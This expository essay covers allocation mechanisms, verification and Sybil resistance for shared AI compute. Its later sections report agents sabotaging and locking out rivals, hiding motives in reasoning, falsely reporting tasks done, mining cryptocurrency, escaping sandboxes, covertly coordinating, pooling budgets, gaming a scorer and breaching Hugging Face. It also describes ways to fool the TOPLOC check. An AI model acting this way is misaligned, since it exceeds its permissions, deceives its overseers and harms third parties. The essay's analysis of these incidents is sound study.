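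The starting budgets are hard to set. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that they depend on expected payments, so the designer has to know how often each agent will have urgent work and how urgent it will be. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that the resulting mechanisms are complex. If the designer expects B to have ten urgent nights a year and B has twenty, B may run out of credits by summer. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a template for such conversions that sets all of an agent's later requests to zero once its balance falls too low.

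A newer result removes the need for central forecasts. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, studies the same rule as in the two-night example, repeated many times. He proves that an agent that knows only its own pattern of needs can secure a minimum value, even if all the others conspire against it. With n agents and equal budgets, that minimum per round is

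(1/n) × the expected highest of n values drawn from the agent's own pattern.

Suppose two agents share the slot and one of them urgently needs it on one night in ten, at random. The chance that at least one of two such draws is urgent is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Half of that is 0.095, which is 95% of the 0.1 chance that a given night is urgent. Over the long run, the agent can get the slot on about 95% of its urgent nights, compared with half under a coin toss.

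The figure 1.283 in the title means that once agents have settled into an equilibrium over many rounds, no other rule could make every one of them more than 28.3% better off. A different rule could produce a much higher total benefit by helping some agents at the expense of others, so the bound doesn't guarantee 78% of the best total.

The guarantee also allows for a shortfall that grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the maximum total shortfall is about ten times as large, so the maximum per round is about a tenth as large.

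The proof assumes a fixed set of agents, a known last round, and values that are independent from one night to the next. An agent with a Friday deadline may have urgent work all week, which violates the last assumption. Identities must also be stable, because an agent that could return under a new name with a fresh budget would have no reason to save its credits. The next section discusses this problem.

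### Scheduling jobs that can wait

In Csóka's model, a request is worthless if it isn't served immediately, but many agents' jobs can wait a few hours or days. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mechanism for this case, SPEC. In its model, each of n agents receives one job per period for T periods, and each job has a private value between 0 and 1. A single server can process one job per period, and a waiting job expires with a fixed probability each period.

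The benchmark is what an agent would get if it used its equal share of the server's capacity to process the best T/n of its jobs. Even an all-knowing planner cannot guarantee every agent that much, because sometimes several agents have important jobs at once and at other times nobody does. With three agents and jobs that expire immediately, the planner can guarantee each agent 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of its benchmark. This guarantee falls to 63% for very large groups and approaches 100% when jobs can wait a long time and there are many periods.

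With n agents, an honest agent reports how many of its waiting jobs are in the top 1/n of those it usually receives, which is the top tenth if there are ten agents. The server then serves a random agent among those that reported at least one such job. An agent could exaggerate, so SPEC keeps a separate account for every pair of agents. The account records, as a debt, how much one agent's reports have reduced the service the other can expect, compared with honest reporting. An agent whose debt to any other exceeds a limit has to report zero until the debt falls. Honest reports raise and lower the debt by amounts that average out to zero, so an honest agent rarely reaches the limit.

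To estimate the effect of a report, SPEC simulates two futures, one with the actual report and one with a typical honest report. Both simulations use the same random events wherever possible, and they can stop once the two queues match. The expected computing time per period, averaged over the whole run, grows with n² and doesn't depend on T. For 100 agents, SPEC tracks 9,900 accounts.

Whatever the other agents do, an honest agent's expected total is at least the planner's guarantee minus an error of about √(nT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error is relatively small only in a long game. Since no job is worth more than 1, the planner's guarantee is at most T/n, and the error is at least that large until T reaches n³. Ten agents with nightly slots would reach that point after 1,000 nights, or nearly three years. A hundred agents with one-minute slots would need a million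 minutes, or nearly two years. The bound is of little use until well after that, but it covers the worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller.

A plain lottery is simpler and gives agents nothing to lie about, but it can do very badly when important jobs are rare. With 200 agents and a 10% chance of expiry each period, an important job has at most a 5% chance of being served under a lottery. SPEC's main weakness for an open network is that it needs a central program to collect the reports, keep the accounts and control the server, so the members must all trust whoever runs that program.

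### Hoarding, inflation, newcomers and the last night

A member that has waited through several quiet months may have enough karma to win every slot for weeks. The pool can cap balances, as BOINC does, but a member at the cap gains nothing by waiting longer and may as well bid for trivial jobs. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) rules out saving entirely. Each buyer gets a fixed budget and spreads it over several items sold together. A pool could sell the next seven nights this way, and an agent would put most of its credits on the night it needed most, but it would have to know its needs a week ahead.

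Inflation matters only when it changes members' shares of the total credits. If the pool doubles every balance, nobody gains or loses priority. Equal grants, however, shift priority toward members with smaller balances. Suppose A has saved 30 credits and B has 10. If the pool gives each of them 20 more, A's share falls from 75% to 62.5%, and A loses part of the priority it earned by waiting.

Newcomers raise a similar problem. If they start with no credits, they can't run urgent work until they have let others go first, but giving them a full grant dilutes everyone else's savings. A pool could give away a few slots by lottery, as BitTorrent does with its free place, so that newcomers could run something without a large grant.

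Credits also become worthless when the pool closes. On the last night, receiving karma doesn't compensate members for waiting, so everyone bids all they have. Members know this in advance, so they also have less reason to wait on earlier nights. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* therefore recommends karma for frequent allocations with no foreseeable end. Csóka's auction can have a fixed end because agents never earn credits and only spend a budget that they planned to use over a known number of rounds.

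Even in a permanent pool, each member eventually leaves. A household that plans to leave on Friday has an incentive to spend its credits by then and stop lending its machine, much as BitTorrent users disconnected when their downloads finished.

### Equal budgets for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency. Each user's agents would spend it in auctions for shared resources, which could include computing power, proprietary data, specialised tools and high-priority slots. The pool could renew the budgets regularly, and large bids might need the user's approval.

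The idea builds on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. It judges fairness by the envy test, which requires that no user prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose A and B have 10 credits each. A buys Monday night for 6, and B buys Thursday night for 8. If A would rather have Thursday and 2 credits left over, it could have outbid B for little more than 8. This reasoning depends on equal budgets, which give every user enough credits to match what any other user spent. The test can still fail when there is only one slot. If A and B both bid all 10 credits for it, the loser is left with credits it can't use and envies the winner.

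Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Equal budgets may not produce equal opportunities, because more capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Auctions that need little skill, such as those with a rising price, would reduce this advantage. People who have no agent, or don't want one to trade for them, would need some other form of representation. An equal division can also lower the total value, as it does in the ten-hour pool.

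They also consider letting people exchange the virtual currency for ordinary money under regulation. If users could buy credits freely, the auction would favour the rich much as a market with real money does.

Equal budgets also don't account for differences in need. A blind person whose agent describes every document and web page may need far more computing than someone whose agent plans holidays. A pool could give the first person a larger budget, but then it would have to check claims of need, and people would have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

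A pool of home machines has a further difficulty because its members also supply the computers. If every household gets the same budget whether or not it lends a machine, free-riding becomes as attractive as it was on Gnutella. If households earn credits by lending, those with the fastest GPUs earn the most, so wealthier households again get priority. The pool could combine the two schemes by giving every household a basic budget and adding a limited number of credits for those that lend machines. The members would have to set that limit themselves, weighing how many machines they need against how much priority they are willing to give owners of good hardware.

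## Checking the work and counting the participants

A pool that awards credits for lending machines has to check that the machines did the work, because otherwise a host can invent answers and collect the credits. If the pool also gives every household a basic budget, it needs an accurate count of households, or one household can register under five names and collect five budgets.

### Running the job again

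The simplest check is to send the same job to two hosts and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a third run can settle which is right. Checking every job this way at least doubles the computing and gives a second stranger access to the data. BOINC projects use this method to check volunteers' results, but they repeat fewer jobs from machines with a long record of correct results, so the average can fall well below two runs per job.

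Comparing two hosts' answers misses errors that both hosts share. If a customer orders answers from a large model and both hosts secretly run the same smaller one, their answers may match. Both copies of a job may also go to the same person. Suppose ten people each run one host, and one of them registers nine extra names. That person then holds 10 of the 19 names and receives both copies 26% of the time.

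Honest hosts can disagree too, because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs perform many additions at once, and the order can vary with the type of GPU, the software version and the way a model is split between GPUs. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the two answers diverge from there.

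A pool can reduce this by sending both copies to the same type of GPU with the same software. It can also use software that always does the additions in the same order, though this usually slows the work. Language models normally pick among likely tokens at random, so the hosts also need the same random seed.

### Random audits backed by a deposit

A pool can save most of the extra computing by repeating only some jobs, chosen at random, and making hosts pay when it catches them. Suppose skipping a job saves a host 1 in electricity and wear, and the host has left a deposit of 20 that it loses if an audit finds a false answer. If the pool audits a fraction p of jobs, the host's expected loss from skipping one is 20p. Skipping is unprofitable when

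20p > 1, or p > 5%.

If 4% of jobs are audited, a host gains an average of 0.2 for each job it skips, and if 6% are audited, it loses 0.2. To make skipping unprofitable, the audit rate must exceed the saving from skipping a job divided by the host's deposit, which is 5% here. If audits catch only half of the false answers they examine, the required rate doubles to 10%.

The deposit has to grow with the number of jobs in progress. Suppose each job costs 1 to run, and a host with a deposit of 20 takes on 100 jobs at once and skips them all. Auditing 5% of jobs will almost certainly catch at least one, but the host saves 100 and loses only 20. The pool can require a deposit of 20 for each unfinished job, or hold back payment for the whole batch until the audits are done, but either rule favours hosts with money to spare.

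Auditors need checking as well. When hosts rarely cheat, an auditor who approves everything without looking is nearly always right. The pool can catch lazy auditors by occasionally sending them answers it knows to be false. Rounding is a more serious problem here than in a simple comparison, because an honest host whose GPU rounds differently could lose its deposit.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

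A referee with very little computing power can settle a disagreement about a very long job. Suppose two hosts have run the same million steps and reached different results. Each reports a hash of its machine's state at the halfway point. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. If the two hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The hosts repeat this on that half, and after 20 rounds they have narrowed the disagreement to one step. The referee reruns that step and charges the losing side's deposit.

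Some blockchains already use this method for ordinary transactions. The referee does almost no work, but someone honest has to run the whole job and object in time, or a false result stands. Those blockchains typically allow about a week for objections. An agent that needs a result before it can plan its next step would have to act on an answer that might later prove false.

The method also requires all parties to use software that produces identical results on every machine. If two honest parties' GPUs round one addition differently, their hashes will differ from that point on, and the search will lead the referee to a step that both parties performed properly.

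### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a rounding-tolerant check for language models. As a model writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Rounding affects the small numbers most, so TOPLOC uses the 128 largest in the last layer, taken once every 32 tokens. It encodes them as a polynomial, which gives a 258-byte fingerprint. With an 8-billion-parameter model, storing all the layer's numbers for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

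The checker runs the same model on the prompt and the finished answer. This is much faster than writing the answer, because the checker has all the tokens and can process them in one pass. The checker then compares its own largest values with the fingerprint. A computer stores each value as a power of two and a few digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

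| What the host ran | Powers that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model and prompt, on various GPUs and software | at most 28 |
| The right model, with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Producing a fingerprint added about a quarter of a millisecond per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues compare this with zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. For a 2,000-token answer from a model the same size, zkLLM would need about 23 days to produce the proof and 18 days to check it.

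Low error rates matter when hosts can lose their deposits. Ong and colleagues report that SVIP, an earlier method, accepts 3% of false results and rejects 4.41% of honest ones. With a deposit of 20 times the cost of doing the work, the audit rate would have to exceed 5.4% to make cheating unprofitable, and an honest host would lose about 5% of the cost of each job to false alarms.

TOPLOC has one serious gap, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A host can write the answer with a small model, run the large model over the finished text once, and submit the fingerprint from that pass. Suppose the large model takes 60 seconds to write an answer, the small model takes 10, and a single pass of the large model takes 2. The cheating host passes the check after 12 seconds of work instead of 60. A checker could use an agreed random seed to test whether the large model would have chosen those tokens,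 but TOPLOC doesn't do this.

Subtle changes are also hard to detect. The margin was small when a host used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and slight retraining or a minor change to the prompt may escape notice. A customer might also search for prompts that magnify rounding errors, to make an honest host fail the check. The checker also needs its own copy of the model and a machine with enough memory to run it. Commercial models whose owners keep them secret therefore can't be checked this way, and auditing by neighbours with small laptops is impractical.

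### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and the chip computes a hash of the software when the machine starts. The customer sends a random number so that the host can't reuse an old reply, and the chip signs the hash and the number with its key. If the signature is genuine and the hash matches the expected software, the customer encrypts the job and sends it.

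This check doesn't require a second run, and rounding doesn't matter because nobody compares answers. It can also keep the data hidden from the machine's owner, which none of the other checks can do. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* advertises a network of personal Macs that works this way. The company claims that the network sends encrypted requests only to verified Apple machines and that owners can't read the prompts.

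Attestation shows which program started, so it can't reveal a bug in that program. It also relies on the manufacturer and on the chip's ability to keep its key secret from someone who has the machine at home. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel server processors with a homemade device that cost less than $1,000. A host with such a key could sign false evidence. Consumer gaming cards generally lack attestation, so a pool that required it would lose many of its GPUs.

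### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Work is harder to check when a customer hires an agent for a whole task, because there is no specified computation to repeat. The agent decides which model to use and how long it should think, and the customer sees only the result. This gives the agent an incentive to profit at the customer's expense, a problem economists call moral hazard. Paying per token makes it worse, because the agent earns more by being wordy and can switch to a cheaper model without telling the customer.

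Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a contract that instead pays the agent a share of the result's value. They assume that the quality of an answer, q, rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the best accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it approaches that accuracy. If the agent receives a share α and pays c per token, it chooses the model and the number of tokens x that maximise αq − cx, where q is the accuracy achieved. If its share is below c ÷ (Mk), it does no work.

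For example, suppose a cheap model can reach 60% accuracy and an expensive one 90%, and that their minimum shares are 1% and 4%. With a 25% share, the agent does slightly better using the cheap model and delivers 57.6% accuracy. With a 26% share, it does better using the expensive model, and accuracy jumps to about 76%. The customer then keeps 56 points of value instead of 43. A customer who raises pay in small steps from a low level may see little improvement and stop too soon.

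Sreenivas and Larson tested six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. When both sides learned by trial and error, they settled on contracts close to those predicted. These questions have known answers, but the customer of a market report may not discover its errors for months, if ever, and so has nothing on which to base the agent's share. Checking which model ran is more useful in such cases, although it doesn't show how hard the agent tried.

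### Pearl: real computing without a customer

A check can also confirm that a machine did the work when the work itself has no value. In a process called mining, some blockchains award new coins to machines that prove they have done a large amount of computing. Bitcoin's mining computations have no use beyond securing its blockchain. Pearl, a blockchain that opened in the spring of 2026, instead uses matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in AI models, so the same work could in principle secure the blockchain and answer a customer's question.

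*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes how a miner can earn coins by multiplying matrices. The miner chooses two matrices and adds noise calculated from both matrices and a number it can't predict. It multiplies the noisy matrices and hashes the intermediate results, and it wins coins if the hash falls below a target. It can then remove the noise with little extra computation to get the true product. The noise prevents shortcuts, so matrices full of zeros take as much work as any others.

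*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, preprint, June 2026) estimates that Pearl's network had the computing power of 320,000 consumer GPUs, used 112 megawatts, and produced no useful AI output. The network almost certainly accepts useless work. Basu wrote a program that multiplied random matrices, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Pearl's own reference program also generates random matrices.

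The claim that the whole network produced nothing useful is less certain. Basu examined 8,012 machines in one mining pool with about 21% of the network's power, and searched the text inside one popular mining program. He found 4,803 phrases related to mining and none related to AI software. The program also used less than 4 GB of GPU memory, too little for a large model. This is good evidence about that program, but he did not inspect the other pools' software. The 112-megawatt figure is also an estimate, equal to 350 watts for each of the 320,000 equivalents.

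At least one service linked to Pearl had real customers. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reports that the cloud company Together AI discounted a model by more than 25%, funded by the expected value of Pearl's coins. Basu argues that Together AI's GPUs served customers separately from the mining. Philpot (2026), in the mining-industry article *Pearl (PRL)*, describes the service as producing mining proofs from work that customers had bought. He agrees that most of the mining had no paying customer, but if he is right about the service, the network's useful output was very small rather than zero.

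Pearl Research Labs does not seem to have answered Basu publicly. Its founder, Omri Weinstein, is one of the three people who proposed the method, and their paper states openly that miners choose their own matrices. The paper defines useful work as work that someone would pay for. By that definition, the protocol allows useful work but does not require it, and a miner who adds real AI work mines an estimated 10–30% slower.

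Basu's economic figures are less reliable. He reports both a 1% and a 72% loss from mining on the same type of GPU, apparently because he mixed coin prices of $0.76 and $0.21. He also links mining to a 38% rise in rental prices for cheaper GPUs and attributes 23 percentage points of it to Pearl, using data-centre GPUs for comparison. But he dates Pearl's launch to about March, while Philpot gives 27 April, so some of the increase in demand may have begun before the network opened. The sharp rise after a public mining program appeared on 15 May fits his explanation better. Agents renting these cheaper GPUs would also have had to pay the higher prices.

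### Faked devices and faked customers

The GPU marketplace io.net had a cruder problem with fake GPUs in April 2024. It rewarded people for connecting GPUs, and many expected it to give them tokens. In The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, chief executive Ahmad Shadid says about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that sellers offered virtual GPUs for this purpose. The network had recently shown more than half a million machines, but io.net's tests confirmed only 120,000, and critics doubted that number too.

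As one defence against fake devices, io.net sent heavy jobs to those it suspected of having no processor behind them and banned them when they failed, according to session notes in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. Such tests work best when they happen at the same time. If each test takes one minute, a single real GPU posing as 60 devices could pass all 60 tests if io.net ran them one after another, but only one if io.net ran them all in the same minute.

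Demirel (2026) explains in *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work* why rewarding only work that a customer has paid for isn't enough to avoid both problems. A receipt can show that a machine did the computing and that it matched an order, but not that the customer and the host are different people.

Suppose a pool adds a bonus of 2 credits whenever a customer pays a host 10. A host can pose as a customer, pay itself 10, and collect the 2 as often as it likes. Demirel proposes destroying part of every payment. If the pool destroys 25%, each fake payment costs the host 2.5 credits and earns it 2, a loss of 0.5. Honest customers bear the same charge.

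### Why names are easy to multiply

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research gave the general argument behind these cases. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. A computer on an open network knows the others only through their messages, and one machine can send messages under any number of names. Unless a central authority vouches for identities, the network's members can only test what each name can do.

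Douceur showed that a machine with ten times the minimum required power can pass such tests as ten machines. If the tests don't all take place at once, it can reuse its power and pass as any number. Requiring recommendations from existing members doesn't solve this either. If a newcomer needs three, an attacker who already has three names can admit as many more as it wants. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and can coordinate their tests to an unrealistic degree. Costly entry can still make extra names unprofitable.

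### What a second name is worth

How much an agent gains from a second name depends on the allocation rule. When agents A, B and C divide the ten GPU-hours equally, each gets 3.33. If C registers twice, four names each have a claim to 2.5 hours. C can use only 4 of its 5 hours, so it gets 4, and A and B get 3 each. The total value falls from 33.3 to 32. If A had registered twice instead, it would have received 5 hours, and the total would have risen to 37.5, because A's work is the most valuable. False names shift hours from honest participants to dishonest ones, but they don't always reduce efficiency.

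False identities can also defeat a VCG auction, in which each winner pays the value the others lose because it took part. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara analysed this in 2004. Suppose a pool sells two slots, each worth 5 to one bidder, and a rival offers 8 for the pair but nothing for a single slot. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both slots and pays 8, but if it bids for each slot under a separate name, each name pays 3, for a total of 6.

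- Under one name, the bidder wins both slots. Without it the rival would have gained 8, so it pays 8.
- Under two names, each name bids 5 for one slot. Without the first name, the best total for the others would be the rival's 8. With it, the second name still gets 5. The first name therefore pays 3, and so does the second, for a total of 6.

A bigger lie does the pool more harm. Suppose the slots are worth only 3 each to the bidder, so the rival should win. If the bidder enters two names and each bids 8 for one slot, both win. Each name pays only for the value the others lose when it wins, and that is zero because the other name's bid of 8 already matches the rival's offer. The bidder gets both slots free, and the total value is 6 instead of 8. Yokoo and his colleagues proved that no auction of such bundles can always find the best allocation and also make honest bidding under one name the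 best strategy.

Splitting its bid between two names helps A here because the rival's bid is all-or-nothing. In the ten-hour pool, where agents can use any number of hours, splitting would hurt A. It pays 17 for its 7 hours under one name, but would pay 20 if it bid for 3.5 hours under each of two names, at 10 per name. Extra names don't benefit an agent under proportional share either.

Credit schemes are more exposed, because an agent can return under a new name to collect a fresh budget or escape a large debt.

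### Ways to limit extra names

The main remedies limit different things, and each excludes somebody or requires people to give something up.

| Remedy | What it makes scarce | Cost in privacy | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | money locked up for each name | low, though others may be able to trace the payment | keeps out people with little money |
| Proof of personhood | verified human beings | may require a body scan, an identity document or a scheduled check | keeps out people who can't or won't take part |
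| Hardware identity | genuine devices | can make a device recognisable wherever it connects | admits only approved manufacturers' products |
| Vouching | trust from existing members | reveals who knows whom | keeps out strangers without contacts |

A refundable deposit limits how many names someone can hold at once, but it does little to stop them from using one name after another. At 5% interest, locking up $50 for a week costs about 5 cents. If a new name comes with credits worth $2, someone can profit by registering, spending the credits and leaving. The pool must either charge an entry fee of more than $2 or let newcomers earn their credits gradually.

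Proof of personhood ties each account to one human being, who might run any number of agents on a single budget. This suits a rule that gives every person an equal share. But an account can be registered to one person while someone else controls it. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that three entities controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards in a system meant to be egalitarian.

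The note *sybil minions* describes how an attacker could fund control of many verified accounts with the credits those accounts receive. Suppose each account receives credits worth $5 a month, and the attacker can hire someone to pass the monthly check for $2. Each account then yields $3 a month, which can pay for more people and accounts. The check proves that a person was present, but not that the person decides how to spend the credits.

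Hardware identity works better for counting machines than for counting people. Someone who buys ten Macs supplies ten machines, so a pool can fairly reward all ten for their work. But if the pool also gave each machine an equal claim to other members' machine time, whoever bought the most hardware would get the most priority. Someone with a stolen attestation key could also create fake devices until the manufacturer revoked the key.

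Vouching is probably the easiest option for neighbours who already know one another. The pool could slow the chain of false recommendations that Douceur described by allowing each household only one sponsorship a year and making newcomers wait a year before they sponsor anyone. Even then, one dishonest household could control two names after a year, four after two years and eight after three. A stricter rule would split the sponsor's basic budget with the newcomer for the first year. Inventing a neighbour would then bring no immediate gain, but honest members would also lose part of their budget for that year when they sponsored a real one.

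## Agents that take resources they were not given

Audits, deposits and limits on extra names apply to agents that request resources. But an agent that can run programs on a machine can also use, without asking, whatever it can reach from there. Agents can overuse a shared service without ill intent, as those that drained the energy reserve did. In other cases, agents have shut one another out of a server, used GPUs for work nobody had requested, or got past controls meant to contain them.

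Of the four best-documented cases of agents taking resources they were not given, two were experiments, and the others were a training run and a test that both went wrong. None comes from ordinary deployment, in which agents work for customers, so the cases can show what agents are capable of but not how often they take resources this way.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which three agents had to share a server. The server ran a backend, the part of an online service that users don't see, written in Python. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model a machine each and told each copy to rewrite the backend in a different programming language. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, but the three agents couldn't all succeed. At first, none of them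 knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the server, and disguised their own software so the others would leave it alone. At least some of them had full administrative control of the server, so they could do much of this without breaking in.

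Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a settlement. The rest never settled. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

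The 98% figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved, because in some of those runs one agent locked out the others before later reversing this and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't simply better at cooperating, because they can also take forceful action faster.

The agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They left apologies in shared files, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a tournament to see which version of the backend performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust proposed the contest because it expected to win, and it reminded itself in its written reasoning not to be seen choosing a favourable test. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up their tasks.

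The tournament ended the fighting, but the agents had decided on their own to choose the language by performance. A principal might instead have chosen a language because the staff knew how to maintain code written in it. If A and B settled a dispute over a neighbour's GPU this way, one household would lose its computing job under rules that neither household had approved.

The instructions conflicted by design, so the experiment shows how agents behave in a conflict but not how often conflicts arise. Anthropic says something it saw in real deployment inspired the test, but gives no details.

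In a second experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. As in the congestion collapse of 1986, the system was busy with traffic that achieved almost nothing.

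### Endless programs and false reports

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a February 2026 experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents ran on rented virtual machines and had their own email accounts and few limits on the commands they could run. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it.

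The researchers made four attempts to draw agents into endless work. In one, a researcher asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed, and the agent stopped after about three minutes. When asked to record the time of each check in the file it was watching, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another attempt, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They kept going for about an hour and began designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, before ending the exchange themselves.

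Other requests used up storage. A researcher asked two agents she did not own to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every message. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. The mail server stopped working after the tenth, when the attachments totaled roughly 100 MB. The agent that received the emails had not warned its owner about the growing load.

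Some agents also gave false reports of what they had done. A researcher pressed one to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting emails. With her approval, it wiped the mail software on its own machine and said the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the account on the provider's website and had to set up the mail software again. In a shared pool, an agent could report that it had released a machine while one of its programs was still running there.

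Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not estimate how common they are. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against giving strangers direct access to an agent. The agents usually did little unless a person prompted them, and they often asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. They wasted resources because people gave them open-ended requests, so the waste is poor evidence that the agents seek more resources.

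### GPUs diverted to cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper, describes a training run that went wrong on servers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The paper presents ROME, a model for agents that write software and carry out other long tasks. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have limited what they could reach.

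Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from servers used to train an AI agent, including signs of cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal machines. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several runs, so the team compared the alert times with the training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it.

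According to the paper, the agent used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

This case comes closest to an agent taking computing power for its own purpose. But the account comes only from the developers, and no outside group appears to have checked it. The developers don't state how much GPU time the agent diverted or whether it obtained any coins.

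The paper calls these events "instrumental side effects" of training. An action is instrumental if it is a means to some other goal. Mining could be instrumental if the agent spent the coins on something its task needed, but the paper reports no such use. The agent may instead have repeated patterns from the code and terminal sessions it learned from, or found mining by chance while trying many different actions. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

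### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they all installed software through the same internal service and found a way to leave messages there.

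The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

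The agents developed their own allocation system. Some coordinated the work and assigned tasks to others. They also agreed on signals for reserving shared equipment or vetoing a change, though these didn't always work. One agent announced that it would proceed unless somebody objected, and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

The agents also combined their budgets. OpenAI had given each agent a limited amount of computing, and the agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent that had far more left. Coordinators also persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but help the group. The limits on individual agents therefore didn't cap how much computing the group could put into one project.

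The agents took resources from several parties. During an earlier round of tests, their heavy traffic knocked out OpenAI's internal software service on 4 July. To get fuller access to the internet, they later used a machine that another company's customer was renting, according to Redwood Research. They also ran code on 41 of the workers, the programs that process data, in Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI's technical report.

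Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

OpenAI's account emphasises the agents' search for solutions, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Either way, they wanted passing scores, and they apparently didn't need to attack anyone to get them. Within hours, they had found a shortcut that the investigators believe would have earned full marks, but they didn't rely on it because they expected the scorer to check their methods.

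Training probably contributed. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that some had learned to improvise channels when the tool was switched off. Training had also rewarded some agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and this behaviour increased over time in one of the runs behind the main model.

Agents may have behaved worse because other agents were present. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined it, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But he adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so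 the board may have mainly attracted agents that were already inclined to behave badly.

The evidence is unusually detailed, but it has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove confidential details. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board.

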